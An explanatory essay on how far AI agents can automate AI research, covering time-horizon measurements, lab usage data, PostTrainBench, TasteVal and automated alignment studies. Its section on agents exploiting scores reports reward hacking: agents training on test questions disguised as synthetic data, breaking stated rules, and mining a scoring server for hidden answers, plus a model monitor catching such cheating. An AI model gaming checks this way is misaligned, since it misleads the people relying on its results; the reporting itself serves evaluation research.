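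The clearest evidence would come from skills that are useful for only one of the two goals. Examples are diagnosing failed training runs, which almost nobody but AI developers needs, and preparing tax returns, which doesn't help AI research. Paleka predicts that for a year or two, public models will perform far below their potential on work unrelated to AI research, because the best staff will concentrate on skills that speed up research. If he is right, models should improve much faster at diagnosing training runs than at preparing tax returns, and modest extra training should produce unusually large gains on tax returns.

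## Coding and engineering

An agent goes about most engineering tasks in AI development, including diagnosing a failed training run, in much the same way. Suppose a training program crashes whenever an engineer restarts a run from a saved copy of the model. She describes the crash to an agent and gives it access to the code. The agent finds and reads the files that save and load models. It runs the existing tests, which all pass, so none covers the fault. It then writes a test that saves a tiny model and loads it again. This test fails, and the error message shows that the loading code looks for a value called "steps" while the saving code now writes "step".

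The agent corrects the name and runs all the tests again. The new test passes, but an older one fails because copies saved last month still use the old name. The agent makes the loading code accept both names, and everything passes. The engineer reads the change and merges it into the code that the whole company shares. The agent's first fix was wrong, but the second error message showed what it had overlooked, and it could try again within seconds.

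For a couple of years the standard test of this skill was SWE-bench, which gives a model an open-source project and a real bug report and checks whether its fix passes the project's tests. When the benchmark came out in late 2023, the best model solved about 2 per cent of the problems, by Clark's account. By spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9 per cent, which left almost no room to measure further progress.

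### Where the loop fails

A code change can pass every test and still be bad. Human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code or broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In the restart example, the agent could have copied the loading code into a second file and repaired only the copy. The tests would pass, but engineers would have to make every later change to that code twice.

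Some faults produce no error message. If the restarted run went back to the beginning of the training text, the model would train on part of the text twice, but nothing would crash, so the agent would have no reason to keep looking. An agent can also lack information that a colleague has, such as the company's plan to delete all the old saved copies next week, which would make supporting both names a waste of effort.

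Long tasks give these problems more chances to occur. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. An agent that makes an unnoticed mistake in 1 per cent of its steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without one. At half that error rate, it has the same chance of completing about 138. Real steps vary in difficulty, but a modest gain in reliability could still double the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

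### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. The time horizon has no maximum, unlike a benchmark score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. AI models and keyword searches flag attempts that may have cheated, and several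 people review the flagged attempts.

METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. In its simplest form the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. Take an invented model with a 12-hour horizon and b equal to 1. It would succeed on 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon would be three hours, a quarter of the headline figure.

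A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

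The human times also come from people who are new to the code. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who may need two hours for a task an engineer on the project could do much faster. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do a day of that engineer's work.

### The November 2026 update

The table combines figures that Clark collected with the newest result.

| Year | Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
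|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 update | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the horizon's doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. Over the longer period since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

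That was faster than METR's own staff had expected. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. She called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

The models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that have no automatic score. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on engineering tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a week's work in every kind of research.

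### Why long tasks are hard to measure

These capabilities "are getting harder to measure", according to the full title of the November update. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model could do nearly all of them, METR had very few failures from which to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to one half. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the estimate of 12 hours. In May, METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

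Longer tasks help, but they are expensive to calibrate. If five engineers each spend a week on one task, METR pays for five weeks of skilled work to get a single data point, and some of the engineers may fail. For long tasks, METR therefore more often has to guess how long a person would need. The November update extends the range with new tasks, but METR had to estimate human times for those too.

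In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 hours or 92. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias that would also affect the trend. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

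Some doublings are also harder than others, even when they come at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By this measure, the recent doublings represent more progress than some of the early ones.

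### What Anthropic's engineers hand over

AI companies can also measure how much agents do in daily work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. The true figure is probably higher, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and the rest includes files that no person wrote by hand. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

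The amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. If an agent writes 200 lines where an engineer would have written 50, the count quadruples but the program does nothing more. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes were useful but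 didn't save the company four years of work.

Success rates are more informative than counts of lines of code. Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions by difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. On the open-ended problems, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26 per cent six months earlier.

Another Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, counting a success only if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. That standard is fairly strict, but the judge sees only the session, so it can't detect a bug that appears two weeks later, and it may miss some of the same errors as the agent. The success rate also depends on which tasks engineers give the agent. Engineers who trust it more may give it harder problems, which would hide some of its progress, or they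 may learn which requests it handles well, which would exaggerate its progress. Neither effect seems likely to explain a rise of 50 points in six months.

In one such open-ended problem, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude examined the running jobs and changed one setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The investigation took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally have expected it to take two to three days.

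The problem was open-ended, but it suited the loop well. Every trial showed whether the job crashed, so Claude could learn something from each one.

Working code also has to be clear enough for other engineers to build on. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on how well Claude's code meets this standard, but many think it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026.

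### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's September 2026 breakdown sorts its agents' work into Epoch AI's six phases. In January, the agents mainly wrote code. By August, researchers were also using them much more for technical help and for monitoring experiments, but still rarely for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Every category of research activity had grown since January, including coding.

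The growth in technical help matches the falling attendance at OpenAI's office hours. Not everyone is glad to need colleagues less. An Anthropic employee said that asking Claude for help with a script was faster than asking a colleague, but also "a lost bid for human collaboration".

In November, OpenAI followed up with success rates. Agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. Checking a training run can therefore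 be easier for an agent than writing difficult software, even though agents have had the most practice at coding and are commonly thought to have mastered it.

The 46 per cent refers to tasks that agents finished without human help. OpenAI's September figures used a looser definition of success, since more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed intervention. The number of interventions doesn't show how much time the agents saved, because some interventions take much longer than others. A researcher who types one sentence after three hours has still saved most of a day, but she may have saved very little if she has to read everything the agent has done before she can correct it.

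Mink adds in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI's September success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. The chart would show a 50 per cent success rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent.

### Tests and real work compared

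If agents complete 46 per cent of OpenAI's two- to four-hour tasks, their 50 per cent horizon on that work is probably no more than a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap discredits METR's chart as a guide to real research.

Naam compares horizons at 80 per cent success. Extending METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's own data, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when he compares similar models. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

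METR had already warned of a gap like this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and it found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it. A researcher's request may be vague, depend on a conversation from last week or turn out to be impossible. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of the objections to his argument, and this objection is serious when the threshold is 80 per cent success. If nobody could fulfil a fifth of the requests, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80 per cent, however short the tasks were.

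The slow growth is harder to explain away, although researchers may be giving better agents more difficult work of the same nominal length. METR's trend is good evidence that models are improving quickly at well-specified engineering. But OpenAI's figures, which are hours at best, are a better starting point for estimating how long an agent can work unsupervised on an ordinary request there.

### The queue for review

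Someone has to check all the code that agents write. Suppose an engineer needs four hours to write a change and a colleague needs one hour to review it, so 40 hours of their combined work produces 8 changes. If an agent cuts the writing time to half an hour, each change takes an hour and a half, and the same 40 hours produces about 27.

| | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time per change | 4 hours | 0.5 hours |
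| Review time per change | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Changes per 40 hours | 8 | About 27 |
| Share of time spent on review | 20 per cent | 67 per cent |

Writing code is now eight times as fast, but output has only a little more than tripled. Even if writing took no time, output would still be limited to 40 changes, five times the original number. Reviews could also become slower, since the reviewer can no longer ask a colleague why she wrote the code a certain way.

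Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. It expects people to stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code is as good as theirs. If they can't keep up, human review will limit the speed of AI development. Other companies are also seeing a rapid increase in code. GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week.

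Anthropic has responded by automating part of the review. Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it can merge. Anthropic also ran this automated reviewer on past changes to its code. It would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's public chat service, before they reached users.

Catching a third of the bugs is a substantial gain, because skilled engineers had written them and the company's checks at the time had missed them. But the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds, so it can't yet replace human reviewers. The result also doesn't include how often it raises false alarms, which people must spend time dismissing. Anthropic attributes the bugs in the test to its engineers, whereas most new code comes from Claude. A Claude reviewer may be worse at finding Claude's mistakes,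 if the misunderstanding that caused a bug also makes the bug look correct.

People may also become worse at reviewing code as they write less of it. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and said, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

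## Experiments with a fixed goal

An engineer has to review an agent's code because a change can pass every test and still be bad. Some experiments need far less review because a single number shows whether a change helped. For example, if the goal is to train a small model to a given accuracy in less time, an engineer can compare two versions of the training code by timing how long each takes to reach that accuracy.

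A person sets the goal and chooses the score. The agent then proposes a change, runs the experiment and measures the result. It keeps the change if the score improves, undoes it if not, and starts again. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes autoresearch, a very small version of this loop by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. The agent may edit only one file, which holds the training code for a tiny language model. It trains each version for five minutes and checks one measure of the result. It kept 20 of about 700 edits. Together, these cut the time needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by 11 per cent. They also helped a model twice as deep.

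This work comes next after coding for two reasons: an agent that can write, run and repair code already has most of the skills it needs, and the results can be scored automatically. Automatic scoring matters because only one edit in 35 was worth keeping, so the agent has to try many. At five minutes each, 700 runs take about 58 hours on one chip. If an expert had to spend an hour judging each result, the same search would take 700 hours of her time, and few companies would bother.

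The score also has to be reliable. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that all do nothing, on a test where luck typically moves the score by a point in either direction. The best of the 100 will look about two and a half points better than the original, so the agent will keep it. Testing that change again on fresh data would expose the mistake, but would take more compute.

### From rerunning a paper to training a model

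The table lists the main tests from easiest to hardest. Each test is scored differently, so percentages in different rows aren't comparable.

| Test | What the agent does | Human standard | Early result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reruns a published paper's code and answers questions about the output | The paper's own results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
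| MLE-bench | Enters 75 past machine-learning competitions | Medal-winning entries | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Chip code | Makes a model's low-level calculations faster | Engineers' existing code | No standard benchmark | No standard benchmark |
| PostTrainBench | Turns small pretrained models into useful ones | 51.1% for the developers' own versions | 9.9% (model of September 2025) | 25–28% (April 2026) |

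In CORE-Bench, the agent installs the software that a paper's code depends on, runs the code and finds the answers in its output. Clark reports that one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved in December 2025. The right answers exist before the agent starts, so the test measures persistence with other people's software more than invention. A high score also doesn't show that an agent can judge whether the paper's conclusions are sound.

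OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data. The agent must choose a method as well as run it, and its score is the share of contests in which it does well enough to earn a medal. Google's Gemini 3, running inside an agent program, did so in about 48 of them. But many entrants have published their methods, so a model may have read some good solutions during its training.

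Chip code, or kernels, should suit the loop even better because it is so easy to score. Clark notes that Meta has had language models write kernels for its own data centres, and that other researchers have used language models to write them for Huawei's Ascend chips. But he finds no benchmark popular enough to show progress over the years, so there is no good public measure of how AI compares with the best engineers.

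*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger piece of AI development, called post-training. This is how developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and it includes further training on selected examples (fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning. The researchers gave agents a small pretrained model, one high-end chip for ten hours, web access and a benchmark on which to raise the model's score, but no training data or starter code. Each agent worked through 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks, which ranged from competition mathematics to health advice.

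In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. Before this training, the model solved none of the 20 problems in a first sample. The agent found a public dataset, filtered out examples that matched the test problems and began training on about 203,000 of the rest. The training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38 per cent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing file and measured a score of 28.7 per cent. A last round of training raised that to 37.3 per cent. The run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, not counting the cost of the chip.

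Averaged over all 28 combinations, the untrained models scored 7.5 per cent and the versions that their own developers had tuned scored 51.1. The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2. In the later conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent reached 27.9.

Clark describes the agents as getting about half of the improvement that human teams get. This is about right for the best agent, whose score of 27.9 per cent is 47 per cent of the way from the untrained models' 7.5 per cent to the human teams' 51.1 per cent. But the first half of the improvement is easier to get than the second. Rank and colleagues found that the untrained models scored 18.1 per cent when the prompt included a few worked examples. Measured from that score, the best agent covered only 30 per cent of the distance to the human teams. Rank and colleagues expected agents to score about 30 per cent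 without much difficulty, mainly by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers properly.

The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. Rank and colleagues found that a single benchmark, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, dominated the ranking, although Epoch AI treats the average as a measure of broad competence in post-training. Models that Opus 4.6 had trained scored 75.9 per cent on that benchmark, not far below the 85 scored by the developers' versions. On creative writing they scored 7.8, against 70.2 for the developers' versions.

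In three cases an agent beat the developer's own version. The largest win was on tool calling, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Google's version. The agent had ten hours on one chip, whereas official post-training can take thousands of chip-hours. But the agent could focus on tool calling, while Google also needed its model to chat, reason, write in many languages and refuse dangerous requests.

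Nearly every agent relied on ordinary fine-tuning and worked on the data and settings. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after a first round of fine-tuning. Rank and colleagues think catching up with the developers will probably take reinforcement learning, training on the outputs of stronger models, or even new methods.

Inventing new methods seems much harder for agents. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could match a training technique that people had recently invented and the models had never seen. The agents again had a number to improve, and used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain.

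### Anthropic's training-speed test

Anthropic's most dramatic result comes from a test it repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The last column of the table below shows how long a program that originally took an hour would take after each speedup.

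| | Speedup | An hour's run now takes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person, 4–8 hours of work | 4 times | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 2.9 times | 21 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 16.5 times | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 30 times | 2 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 52 times | 1.2 minutes |

Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this part of research, and the word seems fair for this kind of task. But the human figure is what someone achieves in a working day, not the most a person could ever achieve.

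The result doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times faster. If one person can make a program four times faster in a day, the program was far from efficient to begin with. Expert teams have spent years tuning the code that trains leading models, so they have already found most of the easy speedups. Large runs also have to pass data between thousands of specialised chips, while the test used a small model on an ordinary processor.

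Gains on code that people already care about are much smaller. Karpathy's agent cut training time by 11 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut OpenAI's serving costs by 20 per cent. A 20 per cent saving on a bill of several billion dollars is still worth far more than a 52-fold speedup of a toy program. I expect the speedup for frontier training to be closer to these gains than to 52-fold.

### The automated alignment study

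In the speed test, the agent only has to find a faster way to do the same calculation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an open problem in alignment and let them invent their own methods.

The problem is how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system. People may have to supervise AI more capable than they are, and some of their corrections will be wrong. If the AI learns only to copy its supervisors, it will copy their mistakes too.

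Wen and colleagues used a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the more capable AI. The small model, the teacher, looked at pairs of chatbot replies and labelled the one it thought people would prefer. The larger model, the student, had to learn the task from those labels, errors included. The score for a training method was the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

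share recovered = (S − T) / (C − T)

where T is the teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after training with the method, and C is the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on correct labels. Suppose T is 60 per cent and C is 80. A method that brings the student to 75 per cent recovers 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over, each with its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings and a server that returned scores. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work. This cost about $18,000 in compute and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

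The agents proposed the ideas, designed the experiments and decided what to try next. One of their methods trained the student on only half of the teacher's labels, favouring examples whose labels matched those of similar examples. The method scored 0.75. Several directions worked that the researchers had expected to fail.

People still chose the problem and how to score the results, and they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that they still reached almost triple the human score. More detailed guidance made results worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, agents rushed into full experiments, whereas agents without one tried a small test first.

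The comparison with the two researchers was unequal. Two people working eight hours a day put in 112 hours over a seven-day week, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. It is fairer to conclude that $18,000 bought a large amount of competent searching on a problem where searching is effective.

Wen and colleagues next tested whether the methods worked on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, which was still about double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. They then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The half-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

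Wen and colleagues report that the method had scored 0.78 on the small models. That was a single attempt with one method, so it is weak evidence that such methods can't transfer, and they suspect that they applied it badly. But they also found that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, and a larger system may not have those peculiarities.

A follow-up study had better results. Anthropic had Claude look for training methods to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

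Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap. Anthropic's full procedure had closed 72 per cent of it in the released Opus 4.8.

This is much closer to real model development than the April study, and it makes the failure on Sonnet 4 seem less likely to apply generally. But the scores are only proxies for good behaviour in use, and Anthropic didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

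The follow-up also compared Claude with 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise methods but could not test and revise them. On deception, the human proposals closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, and Claude's closed 85 per cent. Claude's best method, however, was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Much of Claude's advantage probably came from being allowed more than 150 attempts.

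### When agents exploit the score

An agent can cheat on these scores, just as a model can in training. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without ill intent because the loop keeps whatever scores highest.

PostTrainBench forbade agents to train a model on the questions that would later test it. Agents regularly acknowledged this rule in their notes, but when Rank and colleagues had an AI judge audit the runs, it flagged 23 from a group of newly tested agents. Some agents had copied test questions into the training data and described them as synthetic examples. One had changed only the names in the copied problems.

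Some violations look more like forgetting than deliberate cheating. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it wasn't allowed to use an outside AI service to write training data. After hours of failed attempts, it used the service. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the model.

Runs that the judge flags receive the untrained model's score, so cheating lowers an agent's average if the judge catches it and raises the average if the judge misses it. The most impressive single results therefore need the most checking. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which beat Google's version of Gemma on a tool-calling benchmark, also trained three of the four base models on test questions from that benchmark. The questions were in a public file labelled as training data, which may have misled the agent. The judge presumably did not flag the winning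 run, but it can make mistakes.

The general progress on tool calling is easier to trust, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had no violations in any run and the models it trained still averaged 62.8 per cent on that benchmark, up from 1.5 per cent before training.

Gemini's record also complicates one of Rank and colleagues' conclusions. They suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, because the best agent, Opus 4.6, was also flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs. But Gemini came second overall, less than two points behind. These results don't show that more capable agents are more inclined to cheat, though they may well be better at it.

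The agents in the April alignment study found shortcuts too. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others used the scoring server's responses to work out some of the hidden answers. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found another. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and based the main result on the chat task because it was the hardest to game.

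Even there, the agents could submit unlimited attempts, so some of the 0.97 may reflect luck from picking the best of many tries. The scores of 0.94 and 0.47 on tasks outside the search are better evidence that the leading method was a real discovery. For the same reason, a benchmark score from an agent that could see its own results is weaker evidence than a smaller gain on data the agent never used.

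In the follow-up study, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the agents' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this check caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

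## Choosing questions and judging results

In all of those experiments, people had already chosen the goal and how to score it. Deciding which goals are worth pursuing, and whether a result means what it seems to mean, takes research taste.

Research taste consists of picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. The best models now design experiments for a given problem at least as efficiently as human experts. They are worse than experts at interpreting the results, and there is little evidence that they can pick good problems.

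### Designing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models and making them resist malicious prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published a similar one as an example. That example task is to pick the best 500 million fragments of text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, including German and Zulu. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good text in all nine.

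TasteVal separates planning an experiment from coding it. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports the results. The agent isn't told whether the instructions came from a person or a model. One AI monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions itself. A second sends back any report that contains advice. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

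The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they started, but didn't let them use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard. A model's result is the average of six attempts, so the comparison favours the humans in this respect.

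Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste as efficiency with compute. Suppose an expert needs all 40 hours to reach her final score, and a model reaches the same score in 20. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the model took all 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

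Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the results vary greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes its result. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts', including their salaries.

### Why the multiplier is accelerating

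The compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final results regardless of how much compute was used, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. Scores on this scale have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear change in pace.

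Much of the difference probably comes from diminishing returns within each attempt. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 every time she doubles her compute, from 0.8 after 10 hours to 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that always scores 0.1 more than she does reaches 1.0 in 20 hours and 1.1 in 40, while a model that always scores 0.2 more reaches 1.0 in 10 hours and 1.2 in 40. The second model's final score is only 9 per cent higher than the first's, but its compute multiplier is twice as high.

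The real results fit this pattern.

| Model | Final result (best expert = 1) | Compute multiplier (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.14 | 2.30 |

Between o1 and GPT-5, the final result more than doubled, while the compute multiplier rose by only about 70 per cent. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the final result improved by 13 per cent and the multiplier nearly tripled. This is because the older models improved over a range of scores that an expert passes early on, while the newest are gaining the last few points, which take an expert a large part of her compute. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the oldest and newest models with other models instead of directly with the experts, but those models' progress also slows during an attempt, so the effect should remain.

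The acceleration still matters to a company that is short of chips, because it can reach the same result in half the time. Newer models also keep improving their solutions for longer. After 30 of the 40 hours, 43 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts still found a better solution, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's. But the final results are not getting twice as good every three months.

### What this definition of taste leaves out

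Efficiency is a narrow definition of taste. TasteVal supplies the problem and a fast, reliable score, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that it doesn't test whether a model can pick problems worth solving. To see how much the score helps, they withheld it on four of the tasks and didn't explain how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts the model was compared with could see their scores. Still, researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress, so the lower figure may better reflect their work.

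TasteVal is also much smaller than real AI development. Each attempt runs one experiment at a time on one chip, whereas a leading company runs many at once on thousands. A multiplier of 2 means getting a result in half the time on the same chip. A company couldn't necessarily get the same result with half as many chips, because the results of one experiment can't be used to design another that runs at the same time.

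Another objection is that a researcher can be efficient without having an original idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None contained a component missing from the existing literature, but neither did the experts' submissions. About 72 per cent of them combined known methods, 20 per cent followed a standard recipe and 8 per cent modified a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so TasteVal is a weak test of originality in people or models.

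Models look weaker when they have to choose between experiments without a score to guide them. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing, propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. An agent then attempted all 415 experiments. Three AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no clear evidence that following the rankings was better than running whichever experiment a model had written down first.

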